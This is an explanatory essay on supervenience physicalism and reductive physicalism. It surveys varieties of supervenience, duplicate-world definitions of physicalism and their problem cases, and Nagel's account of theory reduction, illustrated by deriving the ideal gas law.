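# Supervenience Physicalism and Reductive Physicalism, and Whether Reduction to Physics Can Be Completed

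## What physicalism says, and the ideas needed to state it

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical, or is nothing over and above the physical. The philosopher David Lewis explained the idea in 1986 with a dot-matrix picture, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) reproduces. The picture is a grid in which each position either has a dot or has none. The picture as a whole can be symmetrical or cluttered, but the dots determine these features, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Physicalists think that the physical facts are like the dots, and that the facts of biology, psychology and economics are like the symmetry.

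A two-by-two grid shows how many properties of a picture its dots determine. Each of the four positions either has a dot or lacks one, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible pictures, four of which have left-right symmetry. Any property of pictures, such as this symmetry, picks out the set of pictures that have it, and 16 pictures form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis did the same calculation for a grid of a million pixels and got 2^(2^1,000,000) properties. The pixels determine whether a picture has each of these properties, even though almost none of the properties has a name or a short description.

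Philosophers call this relation supervenience, which means that A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supervenience emphasizes the modal word "can" in this definition. If people of the same height in an office all happen to earn the same salary, salary still does not supervene on height, because a pay rise could change that.

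### Levels, worlds and necessity

A property is a way a thing can be, such as being square or being expensive. A fact is something that is the case, such as that the kettle is boiling. One thing can have properties at several levels, where a level is roughly the subject matter of one science or practice. A five-dollar bill, for example, has the chemical property of being made of cotton and linen and the economic property of being worth five dollars. A higher-level fact is one that people state in the vocabulary of a science or practice other than fundamental physics. It is a higher-level fact that the bill is worth five dollars, but not that an electron has a certain mass.

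Philosophers use possible worlds to explain what "can" and "must" mean. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, such as one in which you missed your train this morning. A truth is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, whatever the laws of nature there, as it does that everything red is coloured. An ice cube in a hot pan melts in every possible world that shares our laws of nature, but presumably not in some worlds with other laws, so its melting is only nomologically necessary (from the Greek for "law"). Physicalists need metaphysical necessity, because a property dualist, who thinks that people have mental properties wholly distinct from their physical ones, can agree that a law of nature makes a certain brain state always come with pain. But the dualist denies that the pain would be there whatever the laws linking minds to brains might be. David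 Chalmers holds a view of this sort about consciousness, as Tiehen (2018) notes in *Physicalism*.

Necessity concerns how things must be, which is separate from how anyone could know about them. A truth is a priori if reasoning and a grasp of the concepts are enough to know it, as with the truth that nobody is taller than herself. A truth is a posteriori if knowing it takes observation, as with whether there is milk in the fridge. Philosophers traditionally assumed that every necessary truth was a priori, until Saul Kripke argued otherwise in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Lewis's example is that boiling is identical with a certain process that physicists describe. If any a posteriori truth is necessary, this one is, yet nobody discovered it by reflecting on the word "boiling".

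The basic form of physicalism is supervenience physicalism, the claim that no possible world is exactly like ours in every physical respect but different in some other respect. Philosophers have worked out several formal varieties of it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* presents it as "minimal physicalism", the commitment that all physicalists share. Most philosophers accept that physicalism requires at least this much, though Tiehen mentions an argument by Barbara Montero that it does not.

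Physicalism is a claim about our world, and most physicalists think it could have been false, even though a claim about what holds across all possible worlds looks like a necessary truth. Let S be the full physical description of our world and S* its full description in every respect. If S entails S*, it does so necessarily, but it is contingent that S and S* are the descriptions that fit our world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Whether my aunt's favourite statement entails my uncle's favourite depends on their tastes, even though each particular entailment is necessary.

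Physicalism is a claim about what exists and implies nothing about how research should be done. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that someone can accept physicalism without thinking that neuroscience or physics should ever replace cognitive science.

### From a thesis about language to a thesis about the world

The idea behind physicalism is at least as old as Democritus, who is supposed to have said that all is atoms and the void. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "physicalism" into philosophy in the 1930s. They belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, scientists and mathematicians who regarded metaphysics as nonsense, so the thesis that later writers often attribute to them is about language. It holds that every statement has the same meaning as some physical statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two men may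 not have understood physicalism in the same way. The thesis about language is hard to believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example "Rudolph is anxious", which is unlikely to mean the same as any description of Rudolph's physical makeup, since people understood such sentences long before anyone had heard of neurons.

In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended the mind-brain identity theory, which holds that a sensation is a brain process in the same way that a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge. The theory is about what sensations are, not what the words for them mean. "A flash of lightning" and "an electrical discharge" differ in meaning, and it took research to discover that they refer to the same event. The theory soon met the objection from multiple realizability, the possibility that many different physical properties realize one higher-level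 property. If an octopus and a human can both be in pain, and their nervous systems have little in common, then pain does not look like one kind of brain process.

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson proposed that the mental depends on the physical in a way that does not require mental kinds to match physical kinds. He borrowed this form of dependence, called supervenience, from ethics, where philosophers had held that two people cannot differ in goodness without also differing in character or conduct. Davidson suggested that, similarly, two events cannot differ mentally if they are alike in all physical respects, and an object cannot change mentally without changing physically. He denied that this dependence makes the mental reducible to the physical "through law or definition". If it did, he argued, moral properties could be reduced to descriptive ones, and he saw good reason to believe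 that they cannot. A naturalist about ethics will not accept that premise. Davidson's other comparison is firmer because it rests on the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent formal language with enough mathematics in it has no predicate of its own syntax that applies to all and only its true sentences.

### Three questions in the word "reducible"

Lewis and Davidson agreed that the physical facts fix the mental facts but disagreed about whether this makes the mental reducible. Lewis wrote that "supervenience is reduction" in the case of a picture and its pixels, and he thought the same of mind and matter. He was exasperated that "thousands" recommend supervenience as a way of avoiding reductionism. He also saw that no definition would settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about what "reduction" means.

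Separating three questions resolves some of the disagreement over physicalism. The first is whether the physical facts determine all the other facts. The second is whether higher-level properties are identical with physical properties. The third is whether anyone can derive the higher-level truths from the physical ones.

Whether the physical facts fix a property, whether it is identical to a physical property, and whether its presence can be deduced from physics are questions that can have different answers. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has legal power over lower courts. A physical duplicate of our world, with the same buildings, papers, brains and past, would plausibly contain a court with the same power. But it is much less plausible that having this power is identical to some property in physics. Boiling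 is a better candidate for identity, but philosophers disagree about whether someone who knew all the physics and had the concept of boiling could work out by reasoning alone that a kettle was boiling.

"Derive" is ambiguous. In Ernest Nagel's 1961 account, which became the classic account of reduction between theories, one theory reduces to another when it follows logically from the other together with bridge laws, statements that link the terms of the two theories. Scientists may have to discover the bridge laws by experiment. A priori entailment is stricter, because the reasoner must reach every other truth without further observation, starting from the physical truths and a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what those truths require. Someone who thinks this entailment holds may still think the calculation is hopeless in practice for human scientists with finite computers.

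Many philosophers find identity too strong and supervenience too weak, so two more notions have entered the debate, realization and grounding. A physical property realizes a higher-level property by playing the causal role that defines it, as a spring and a latch do for a mousetrap. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, an apple is red in virtue of being a particular shade of red. Unlike supervenience, grounding has a built-in direction. The Blog of the APA's *Grounding Physicalism and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) quotes Shamik Dasgupta, who traces much of the recent interest in grounding to the feeling that identity, analysis and supervenience all fail to capture the physicalist picture fully.

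In the table, "derivation" means a priori derivation by a reasoner with unlimited time and memory, and "fixing" means fixing with metaphysical necessity. "Open" means people who hold the view may answer either way.

| View | Do the physical facts fix the rest? | Are higher-level properties identical with physical ones? | Can the reasoner derive the higher-level truths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervenience physicalism | Yes | Open | Open |
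| Type identity theory | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Realization physicalism | Yes, on the usual reading | No, physical properties realize them | Open |
| Grounding physicalism | Disputed among grounding theorists | Open | Open |
| A priori physicalism | Yes | Open | Yes |
| A posteriori physicalism | Yes | Open | No |
| Property dualism and strong emergentism | No, at most with the help of extra laws | No | No |

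Strong emergentists, in the last row, hold that some complex systems have properties or powers that the physical facts and laws alone do not necessitate. Lewis answers yes in all three columns. Davidson is harder to place. He accepted that the physical fixes the mental, and he identified individual mental events with individual physical events but made no such claim about properties. He also denied that any strict law leads from physical descriptions to mental ones.

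### Which physics?

Physicalism also needs a definition of "physical". The obvious one is that a property is physical if it is the sort of property that physical theory describes, such as mass or charge. Carl Hempel raised a dilemma for this definition in 1969. If "physical theory" means current physics, physicalism is probably false, because current physics is probably incomplete or mistaken somewhere, and the world will contain properties it doesn't describe. If it means the finished physics of the future, nobody knows what physicalists are asserting. Finished physics might even include minds among its basic items, in which case a dualist could accept physicalism.

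One standard reply is to define the physical by current physics, or something close to it. Lewis thought the current inventory of fundamental properties was incomplete, but he also thought physicists already understood ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and he expected them to complete the inventory in the same style. Any fundamental properties still undiscovered would then belong, like mass and charge, to very small things that come in large classes of exact duplicates, and the same properties and laws would occur in both living and dead matter. This version of physicalism has definite content, since a basic force that acted only inside brains would count against it. Andrew Melnyk ties physicalism more tightly to current physics and accepts the risk of doing so.

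The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that medieval impetus physics is false, but impetus, the property it ascribed to moving bodies, is plainly a physical property. A world where bodies had impetus could be purely physical. This is a good objection to using actual physics to define "physical" for every possible world, but a much weaker objection to Lewis's expectation about our own.

The other standard reply, the via negativa, leaves physics out and defines the physical by what it is not. The crude version, which counts whatever is not mental as physical, has two problems. An identity theorist who says that pain is a brain process would be saying that pain is both mental and not mental, and the vitalists' life force would count as physical, since it was not supposed to be mental. Jessica Wilson's more careful constraint excludes only fundamental mentality, so a brain process can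 be a pain provided that pain is not among the basic ingredients of the world. Taken alone, her constraint still allows the life force to count as physical. Tiehen also lists philosophers who argue that the appeal to an ideal physics has enough content, and others who start from tables and rocks and count as physical whatever a complete account of the intrinsic nature of such objects would include.

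The dilemma is less troublesome for disputes about reduction than for a definition. These disputes are about kettles, cells, brains and banks, and the relevant physics is mostly the part that Lewis considered well understood.

### How many philosophers accept it

The latest PhilPapers survey of philosophers, from 2020, covered physicalism only as a view of the mind, and a philosopher who doubts physicalism about consciousness may still accept it for chemistry. Of the 1,733 respondents who answered the question, 51.9 percent accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32.1 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. About 23 percent of the invited philosophers completed the survey, so the figures may not match the profession exactly. They are still hard to reconcile with the statement in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that physicalism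 is "a near-universal position" in philosophy and cognitive science, at least for philosophy.

The survey also asked about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no conscious experience. Among 1,610 respondents, 24.4 percent thought zombies metaphysically possible, 16.4 percent thought them inconceivable, and 36.5 percent thought them conceivable but impossible. An a posteriori physicalist gives the last answer, holding that the physical facts necessitate consciousness but that reasoning alone could not show this. Roughly two in three of those who ruled zombies out did not think they could do so a priori.

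The 748 respondents were more evenly divided over which notion is most useful for relating one level to another, and some chose more than one. Grounding received 29.1 percent, supervenience 24.7 percent and realization 21.0 percent. Identity, which Place and Smart had relied on, came last of the four options in the PhilPapers survey, with 11.5 percent.

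## Supervenience physicalism, or the claim that physical facts fix all others

For roughly thirty years after Davidson's *Mental Events*, philosophers regularly defined physicalism in terms of supervenience, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005). A precise definition must specify whether to compare two people in one world, two people in different possible worlds, or two whole worlds.

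### Weak, strong and global supervenience

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim distinguished weak from strong supervenience in 1984. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every", → means "if ... then", and x ≈ᴮ y means that x and y have exactly the same B-properties.

A supervenes weakly on B when things in the same world that match in their B-properties also match in their A-properties:

∀w, ∀x and y in w: x ≈ᴮ y → x ≈ᴬ y

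A supervenes strongly on B when this holds even for things in different worlds:

∀w₁, ∀w₂, ∀x in w₁, ∀y in w₂: x ≈ᴮ y → x ≈ᴬ y

A supervenes globally on B when any two worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties have the same overall pattern of A-properties:

∀w₁, ∀w₂: w₁ ≈ᴮ w₂ → w₁ ≈ᴬ w₂

Whether people have asserted anything true supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on which propositions they have asserted. If two people in one world have made exactly the same assertions, then either both have asserted a truth or neither has. But if two people in different worlds each assert only that it is raining in Paris, and it is raining there in just one of those worlds, only one of them has asserted a truth. Global supervenience fails too, since two worlds can contain the same assertions and different weather.

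Global supervenience can hold where strong supervenience fails. One example is the property of being gold in a world that contains silver. A gold nugget in a world with silver has this property, while a gold nugget alone in its world lacks it. Both nuggets are gold and not silver, so the property does not strongly supervene on being gold and being silver. It does globally supervene on them, because the distribution of gold and silver across a world determines which things have it. R. Cranston Paull and Theodore Sider devised a case with this structure in 1992. Strong supervenience fails here because the higher-level property is relational, while being gold and being silver concern only the nugget itself. Robert Stalnaker proved that global supervenience, on its strictest reading, entails strong supervenience if the base includes every property definable from the original ones in logical vocabulary.

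Global supervenience claims are easy to misjudge because they concern every pair of worlds. In 1987 Brad Petrie used an example like this one. One world contains a red cube and a green cube, and another contains a green cube and a green ball. The red cube has the same shape as the other world's green cube but a different colour, so colour does not supervene strongly on shape. Petrie thought colour might still supervene globally on shape, since the two worlds contain different shapes. Paull and Sider replied that if these worlds are possible, so are a world containing only a red cube and a world containing only a green cube. Those two worlds have the same shapes but different colours, so global supervenience fails too.

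Weak supervenience is too weak for physicalism. It allows a world physically just like ours in which nobody has a mind, so long as physically identical people within each world match mentally. But after Kim argued that strong supervenience would commit Davidson to the strict laws linking mind and body that he denied, Davidson said he had meant only the weak kind. Simon Blackburn pointed out that anyone who holds this position needs to explain why physically identical people can differ mentally across worlds but not within the same world. In the example about assertions, the weather explains why truth behaves this way, but no comparable explanation comes to mind for thoughts and brains.

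Kim also stated strong supervenience in a more demanding way, using □ for "necessarily" and ∃ for "there is":

□∀x∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

In words, whenever a thing has an A-property F, it has some B-property G such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. The two formulations differ in the case of a property and its negation. Two things cannot differ in being red without differing in being not-red, so being red supervenes on being not-red in the sense of the earlier formula. But being not-red doesn't necessitate being red. The two formulations agree if the B-properties include every property one can build from them with "not", "and", "or" and "some". This assumption matters to whether supervenience yields definitions.

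### Why physicalists compare whole worlds

A forgery of El Greco's *A View of Toledo* that matched the original molecule for molecule would have the same colours, but El Greco would not have painted it, and it would sell for less. The paintings' different histories explain the difference in price, so nothing non-physical is needed. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth story suggests something similar about thought. The liquid that people on Twin Earth call "water" is not H₂O, so when you and your counterpart there each think "water is wet", you seem to be thinking about different liquids, even if nothing inside your heads explains the difference. A duplicate of an entire world avoids these problems because it includes El Greco, the auction house and the oceans. Kim noted that strong supervenience can also handle such cases if the physical base includes people's relations to their surroundings.

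Even a comparison of whole worlds can be too loose. Such a comparison pairs off the inhabitants of two worlds one to one. A weak version of global supervenience requires only that if some pairing matches everyone physically, then some pairing, perhaps a different one, matches everyone mentally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this allows a world physically just like ours in which Taylor Swift and the philosopher Peter Singer have exchanged mental lives. An intermediate version requires a single pairing that matches everyone both physically and mentally, but it still lets two physically indistinguishable individuals swap minds. Physicalists need the strict version, on which every pairing that matches everyone physically also matches everyone mentally.

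### The duplicate-world definition

The standard formulation, which Daniel Stoljar gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism*, applies to any world and not only to ours. Physicalism is true at a world w if and only if every physical duplicate of w is a duplicate of w in all respects. Writing ≈ᴾ for a match in all physical respects and ≈ for a match in all respects:

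Physicalism is true at w if and only if ∀v: v ≈ᴾ w → v ≈ w

Unlike global supervenience, which covers every pair of worlds, this definition covers only pairs that include w. Two worlds full of angels could therefore match physically but differ mentally without making physicalism false in our world, provided neither was a physical duplicate of ours.

The best argument for the definition is that it classifies views about the mind correctly while requiring very little. The identity theory satisfies it, since anything supervenes on itself. Functionalism, which holds that being in pain is having some state with a certain causal role, also satisfies it, at least if a physical duplicate of our world has the same physical laws. Tiehen points out that property dualism about consciousness does not satisfy it.

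The definition also doesn't imply anything about what scientists will achieve. The physical facts could fix which things are money even if no physicist could ever list the arrangements of particles that count as money. A failed reduction is therefore evidence against the view only if it gives us reason to think that the physical facts don't fix all the others.

The view can still be refuted. Any successful reduction of the mental to the physical would make the mental supervene on the physical, so a single possible case of physical duplicates that differ mentally would refute both reductive and supervenience physicalism. Chalmers's zombie argument has this form, and it does not depend on anyone first proposing a reduction of consciousness.

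Barbara Montero denies that physicalism requires even supervenience. She imagines a world whose chemical or biological properties are fundamental and only contingently linked to its physics. A physical duplicate of that world could lack those properties, so physicalism is false there by Stoljar's definition. Yet minds in that world are nothing over and above its other properties, and nobody would call it dualist in the traditional sense. The case does not seem very damaging, because physicalism is a thesis about everything, and a world with fundamental biology looks like a counterexample to it even if its minds are unproblematic. Someone who uses "physical" broadly enough to include chemistry and biology can instead reply that a world without those properties is not a full physical duplicate.

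### Ghosts, blockers and a stray molecule

Stoljar's definition is too strict if ghosts are possible. Philosophers use the term "epiphenomenal ectoplasm" for pure experience that has no effect on anything. A world just like ours except for some added ectoplasm would be a physical duplicate of ours but not a duplicate in all respects, so the definition implies that if physicalism is true, such a world is impossible. But many physicalists think only that ghosts don't exist, not that they are impossible.

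Frank Jackson considers only minimal physical duplicates of our world, which contain everything physical in our world and nothing else except what those physical things require. A duplicate with added ectoplasm is not minimal, so it no longer counts against physicalism. Lewis set aside worlds with "alien" properties, which nothing in our world has and which cannot be constructed from properties that things here do have. Chalmers instead required physical duplicates of our world to share all its positive properties, which are those a thing keeps no matter what else is added to its world. Being a mother is positive, but being childless is not, since a child could be added. A duplicate with an added ghost still has all our world's positive properties, so it meets this requirement.

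John Hawthorne's example of blockers shows that these repairs are not equivalent. Suppose that a certain brain state guarantees pain unless a non-physical item, a blocker, is present, and that our world happens to contain no blockers. Minimal duplicates of our world contain none either, so everyone in that brain state is in pain in all of them, and physicalism is true of our world under Jackson's definition. But the brain state alone is not enough for pain, since blockers must also be absent. Physicalism is false under Chalmers's definition, because adding a blocker to a physical duplicate of our world removes a pain.

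*Emergentism and supervenience physicalism* (Howell, 2009) adapts Chalmers's idea by requiring that every physical duplicate of our world either duplicate it in all respects or contain such a duplicate as a proper part. The table shows whether each definition lets physicalism be true of our world if inert ghosts are possible elsewhere, and whether it does if blockers are. Physicalists who accept both intuitions want "yes" for ghosts and "no" for blockers.

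| Definition | Can physicalism be true if inert ghosts are possible? | Can it be true if blockers are possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Stoljar's plain duplicates | No | No |
| Lewis's ban on alien properties | Yes | Yes |
| Jackson's minimal duplicates | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers's positive duplicates | Yes | No |
| Howell's proper parts | Yes | No |

Howell admits that his version lets physicalism be true of our world even if a physical duplicate of it could contain thinking rocks, because that duplicate would be our world with thoughts added. He accepts this because he thinks such a world would be weird without making ours weird. That seems reasonable for anyone who already grants that ghosts are possible, since a thought attached to a rock is not much stranger than a thought attached to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless treats the right response to blockers as an open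 question, and lists denying that they are a problem for physicalism at all as one option.

None of these repairs helps with Kim's example of a world that differs physically from ours by one ammonium molecule in Saturn's rings. Because that world is not an exact physical duplicate of ours, the definitions imply nothing about who has a mind there, and they are consistent with everyone on its Earth being a zombie.

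Strong supervenience helps a little, because it requires people with the same physical properties to match mentally, whatever happens near Saturn. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* raises the same problem with two women whose only physical difference is an electron in a toenail. Horgan's proposal to compare regions of space instead of people would solve this, since the regions could leave out the toenails. A small change in the right part of a brain might make a large mental difference, so the alternative requirement that small physical differences make only small mental ones is probably false.

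The simplest reply is that physicalism need not settle the matter. We know from ordinary evidence that molecules near Saturn don't affect who is conscious on Earth. If we discovered that they did, we would have learned something astonishing about which physical facts matter to consciousness, but not that anything non-physical was involved. This reply seems right, though it assumes that some physicalist account of the connection would be available.

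### Supervenience without physicalism

A more serious objection is that supervenience may not be enough for physicalism. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was a non-natural property, but also that two things alike in every natural respect must be equally good. If the natural facts are physical, his moral properties supervene on the physical with what looks like logical necessity. Yet a world containing non-natural goodness is not purely physical. Thomas Polger argues that a physicalist cannot accept Moore's properties but can accept the unexplained supervenience. Even if he is right, supervenience does not rule out the properties.

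Similarly, necessitation dualists think that mental properties are something extra, but that physical properties produce them in every possible world. One argument for this view starts from Sydney Shoemaker's claim that what a property enables things to do makes it the property it is. For example, part of being negatively charged is being attracted to positive charges, so a world where this law failed would not contain negative charge at all. If all laws of nature are necessary in this way, then so are any laws by which brains give rise to non-physical pains. Jessica Wilson used this possibility to argue that supervenience does not rule out emergentism.

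In Kit Fine's example, any world that contains Socrates also contains the set whose only member is Socrates, so the facts about the set supervene on the facts about him. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the set is a very different sort of thing from the man. The example does not depend on a disputed view of minds or morals.

Necessarily existing things supervene even more trivially. If God exists in every possible world, no two worlds can differ in whether God exists, so God's existence supervenes on every fact, including unrelated ones such as the name of somebody's cat. Numbers raise the same problem for a physicalist who means "everything" literally.

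Supervenience allows these cases because it is only a pattern of variation, which can hold in both directions. The surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume, and its volume supervenes on its surface area. Sometimes the relation holds in only one direction. A washing machine and a paper bag differ physically but not mentally, since neither has mental properties, so the physical does not supervene on the mental. This follows from facts about minds and bodies, not from the meaning of "supervenience". Even when the relation holds in only one direction, that does not show that one side produces or explains the other.

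Some physicalists add a claim about what things are made of. Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson, for instance, proposed that everything concrete is composed entirely of basic physical objects. This would exclude immaterial souls even if their states supervened on the states of bodies. But it would not exclude Moore's goodness or a necessitation dualist's pains, which are supposed to be extra properties of physical things.

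### Can Hume's principle close the gap?

David Hume denied that there are necessary connections between distinct things. If he was right, and a pain is distinct from everything physical, then some physical duplicate of our world lacks that pain. So if pains supervene on the physical with metaphysical necessity, they are not distinct from it, and necessitation dualism is incoherent. The same reasoning would rule out Moore's combination of views. The argument would therefore show that supervenience is enough for physicalism.

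Socrates and the set containing only him are a problem for the principle because they are distinct, yet neither can exist without the other. A defender could restrict the principle to concrete things that exist contingently. But it would then not apply to sets and numbers, so it could not show that everything that supervenes on the physical is physical.

The word "distinct" also creates a problem for non-reductive physicalists, who believe that the physical necessitates mental properties that are not identical with physical ones. If all non-identical properties are distinct, Hume's principle counts against these physicalists as much as against the necessitation dualist. If only some are, they need to explain which ones. They cannot do this by appealing to supervenience, because the necessitation dualist accepts it too. The dualist also has a reason to reject Hume's principle, having accepted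 Shoemaker's view that properties are necessarily connected with what they do.

Howell defends supervenience physicalism without Hume's principle. He grants for the sake of argument that laws are necessary, and supposes that a physical configuration C necessarily gives rise to a new, fundamental pain. He argues that the tendency to produce that pain must then be part of what makes C the property it is, because otherwise nothing would distinguish C from a similar property that lacked the tendency. But a basic tendency to produce something fundamentally mental is not physical, so C does not belong in a purely physical base. A duplicate of only the purely physical part of the world would lack the pain, so the dualist's case would not satisfy the definition of supervenience physicalism.

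Howell illustrates this with "schmairs", which are exactly like chairs except that a zombie who sits in one becomes conscious. A schmair need not be conscious itself, but a world whose basic constituents include schmairs is not purely physical. A dualist might reply that C just happens to produce pain in every possible world, and that producing pain is not part of what C is. Howell answers that what holds in every possible world is not an accident. If no world contains C without pain, something about C must explain why.

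The argument casts some doubt on the necessitation dualist's position, but it relies heavily on the notion of fundamental mentality. Physicalists also think that certain brain states necessitate pain, and they don't conclude that those brain states are partly non-physical. The dualist's C is different because the pain it produces is fundamental. To apply Howell's test, one must therefore already know whether pain is fundamental, which is much of what the physicalist and the dualist disagree about. Howell also defines the physical, for debates about the mind, as whatever is fundamental, contingent and neither conscious experience nor representation. Moore's goodness is neither experience nor representation, so Howell has no obvious way to exclude it.

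### Horgan's demand for an explanation

Even if some version of supervenience held in all and only the physical worlds, it would not explain why the mental varies with the physical. Kim listed several possible explanations, including causation, the relation of wholes to their parts, the meanings of words, and a divine plan of the sort Malebranche and Leibniz believed in. Some emergentists held that there was no explanation and that we should accept the connection "with natural piety". Supervenience is compatible with all of these views, though supervenience that holds with metaphysical necessity leaves less room for merely causal explanations.

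Terence Horgan argued in 1993 that physicalists need supervenience that can be explained in a way acceptable to a materialist. He called this "superdupervenience", a word William Lycan had coined. It is easy to explain why being water supervenes on being H₂O: they are the same property. By contrast, the electrical conductivity of metals varies with their thermal conductivity because of a law of nature, the Wiedemann-Franz law. Physicalists cannot rely on an unexplained law linking pain to physical properties, because a dualist could accept such a law too.

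Melnyk (1999), in *Supercalifragilisticexpialidocious*, makes the demand more precise. He imagines two people whose only physical difference is that one is slightly closer to a distant galaxy, yet only that person can think. Strong supervenience permits this, since the two people differ physically. A good theory might explain why the distance matters, but if it is a brute fact that this physical condition necessitates thought, Melnyk sees no sense in which the thinking is physical. A dualist who believes that brains cause states of the soul does not have to call those states physical, and Melnyk doubts that replacing causation with a stronger necessity would change this.

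The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that mental phenomena might be entirely due to physical phenomena in a way that humans can never explain. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants an explanation that people can understand, but it does not affect Melnyk, who accepts mysteries. He objects to necessities that have no explanation, known or unknown.

The explanations of supervenience most often proposed appeal to realization or grounding. Melnyk favours realization. If a brain state realizes pain because of the laws of physics, anyone in that brain state is in pain in any world with those laws. Supervenience follows, but it becomes what Melnyk calls "an idle wheel", because the claim about realization already captures what physicalists wanted. He also thinks this explanation makes the mental reducible in one good sense, because physics, together with a posteriori statements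 identifying mental properties with functional ones, would explain the laws of psychology.

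## Reductive physicalism, or the claim that higher-level properties are physical properties

Reductive physicalists explain why the physical facts fix the other facts by claiming that higher-level properties are physical properties, or that higher-level theories follow from physics. The first claim is about properties, such as temperature, and the second is about sets of statements, such as the laws of heat. *Two Approaches to Reduction* (2023) draws a similar contrast between "ontology-first" and "theory-first" approaches.

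### Deriving one theory from another

In *The Structure of Science*, Nagel defined reduction as the explanation of a theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by a theory that usually comes from another field. Some reductions are straightforward. Galileo's laws of falling bodies, for example, were reduced to Newton's mechanics, and this is not puzzling because both use the same concepts to describe motion. Reduction is harder to understand when the higher-level laws contain a term that the lower-level theory lacks, such as "temperature", which appears in thermodynamics but not in the basic assumptions of mechanics.

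Nagel set two formal conditions for reducing a higher-level theory to a lower-level theory that lacks one of its terms. Connectability requires bridge laws, which are added assumptions that link the missing term to terms of the lower-level theory. Derivability requires that all the higher-level laws follow logically from the lower-level theory together with the bridge laws.

Bridge laws are necessary because a valid argument cannot normally have a word in its conclusion that is missing from its premises. There are trivial exceptions, such as the inference from "snow is white" to "snow is white or temperatures are rising". But any statement can follow the "or", including the denial of a law of heat, so physicists cannot derive the law this way.

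### The gas law, step by step

Suppose N molecules, each of mass m, are moving in a cubical box with sides of length L and volume V = L³. The molecules are tiny, perfectly elastic balls that exert no forces except when they hit something. Ignoring their collisions with each other makes the arithmetic easier and does not change the result.

1. A molecule that hits the right-hand wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ.
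2. It returns to that wall after a time 2L/vₓ, so the average force it exerts is 2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L.
3. Pressure is force divided by area, and the wall's area is L², so the molecule contributes mvₓ²/L³ = mvₓ²/V. Adding up all N molecules gives PV = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average.
4. If the molecules favour no direction, ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average squared speed. Writing ε for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩, we get:

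PV = (2/3)Nε

Newton's laws do not guarantee step 4, since the molecules could all be moving only left and right. Nagel's own version uses a more general statistical assumption, that a molecule is as likely to be in any one small range of positions and velocities as in any other, within limits set by the total energy. So the "mechanics" in this reduction includes a hypothesis about what gases consist of and an assumption about probabilities.

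Experimenters with thermometers had meanwhile found that PV is proportional to absolute temperature for a fixed amount of gas. In modern notation the law is:

PV = NkT

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The experimental law follows from the mechanical result if we add one more premise:

ε = (3/2)kT

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a very warm room, this bridge law gives a mean kinetic energy of 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A nitrogen molecule with that energy moves at about 520 metres per second, and a much lighter helium atom at about 1,370. Both gases are at the same temperature, so temperature corresponds to the molecules' mean kinetic energy rather than their speed.

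We can use mechanics to calculate the kinetic energy of a gas's molecules without the bridge law. For a litre of gas at atmospheric pressure, PV is about 101 joules, so the molecules have about 152 joules of kinetic energy in total. If we also know the number of molecules, we can calculate the average energy per molecule in joules. But we can't derive the gas's temperature, because none of the premises mentions temperature.

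Nagel used this point against Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had imagined an intelligence that could predict everything from the positions and momenta of all particles and the forces between them. Nagel argued that such an intelligence could not validly infer even the temperature of a gas without an extra premise. His logic is correct, but the point is about vocabulary, and Nagel himself denied that it was evidence of any division in nature between the mechanical and the thermal.

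### What kind of statement is a bridge law?

The bridge law for gases doesn't define "temperature", since people can say that their milk is at 10°C without ever having heard of molecules. Nagel considered the reply that scientists have since redefined "temperature" as molecular energy. He answered that, if they have, mechanics implies a new sentence that looks like the old gas law but means something else. Scientists would still need a premise linking temperature in the new sense to what thermometers measure.

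The bridge law could instead be a convention that physicists adopted because they had no other way to assign a value to the energy of molecules. Or it could be a factual hypothesis, which physicists can test by calculating that energy from other measured quantities, such as a gas's viscosity. Nagel thought either answer could be right, depending on how a physicist sets out the theory.

He also held that the lower-level theory must have independent evidence and should improve the higher-level one. A valid derivation is not enough, since anyone can derive a law from premises chosen for the purpose. The theory of gases does well on both counts. Physicists can calculate the number of molecules in a litre of gas from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a fluid (Brownian motion), or from the structure of crystals, and the answers agree.

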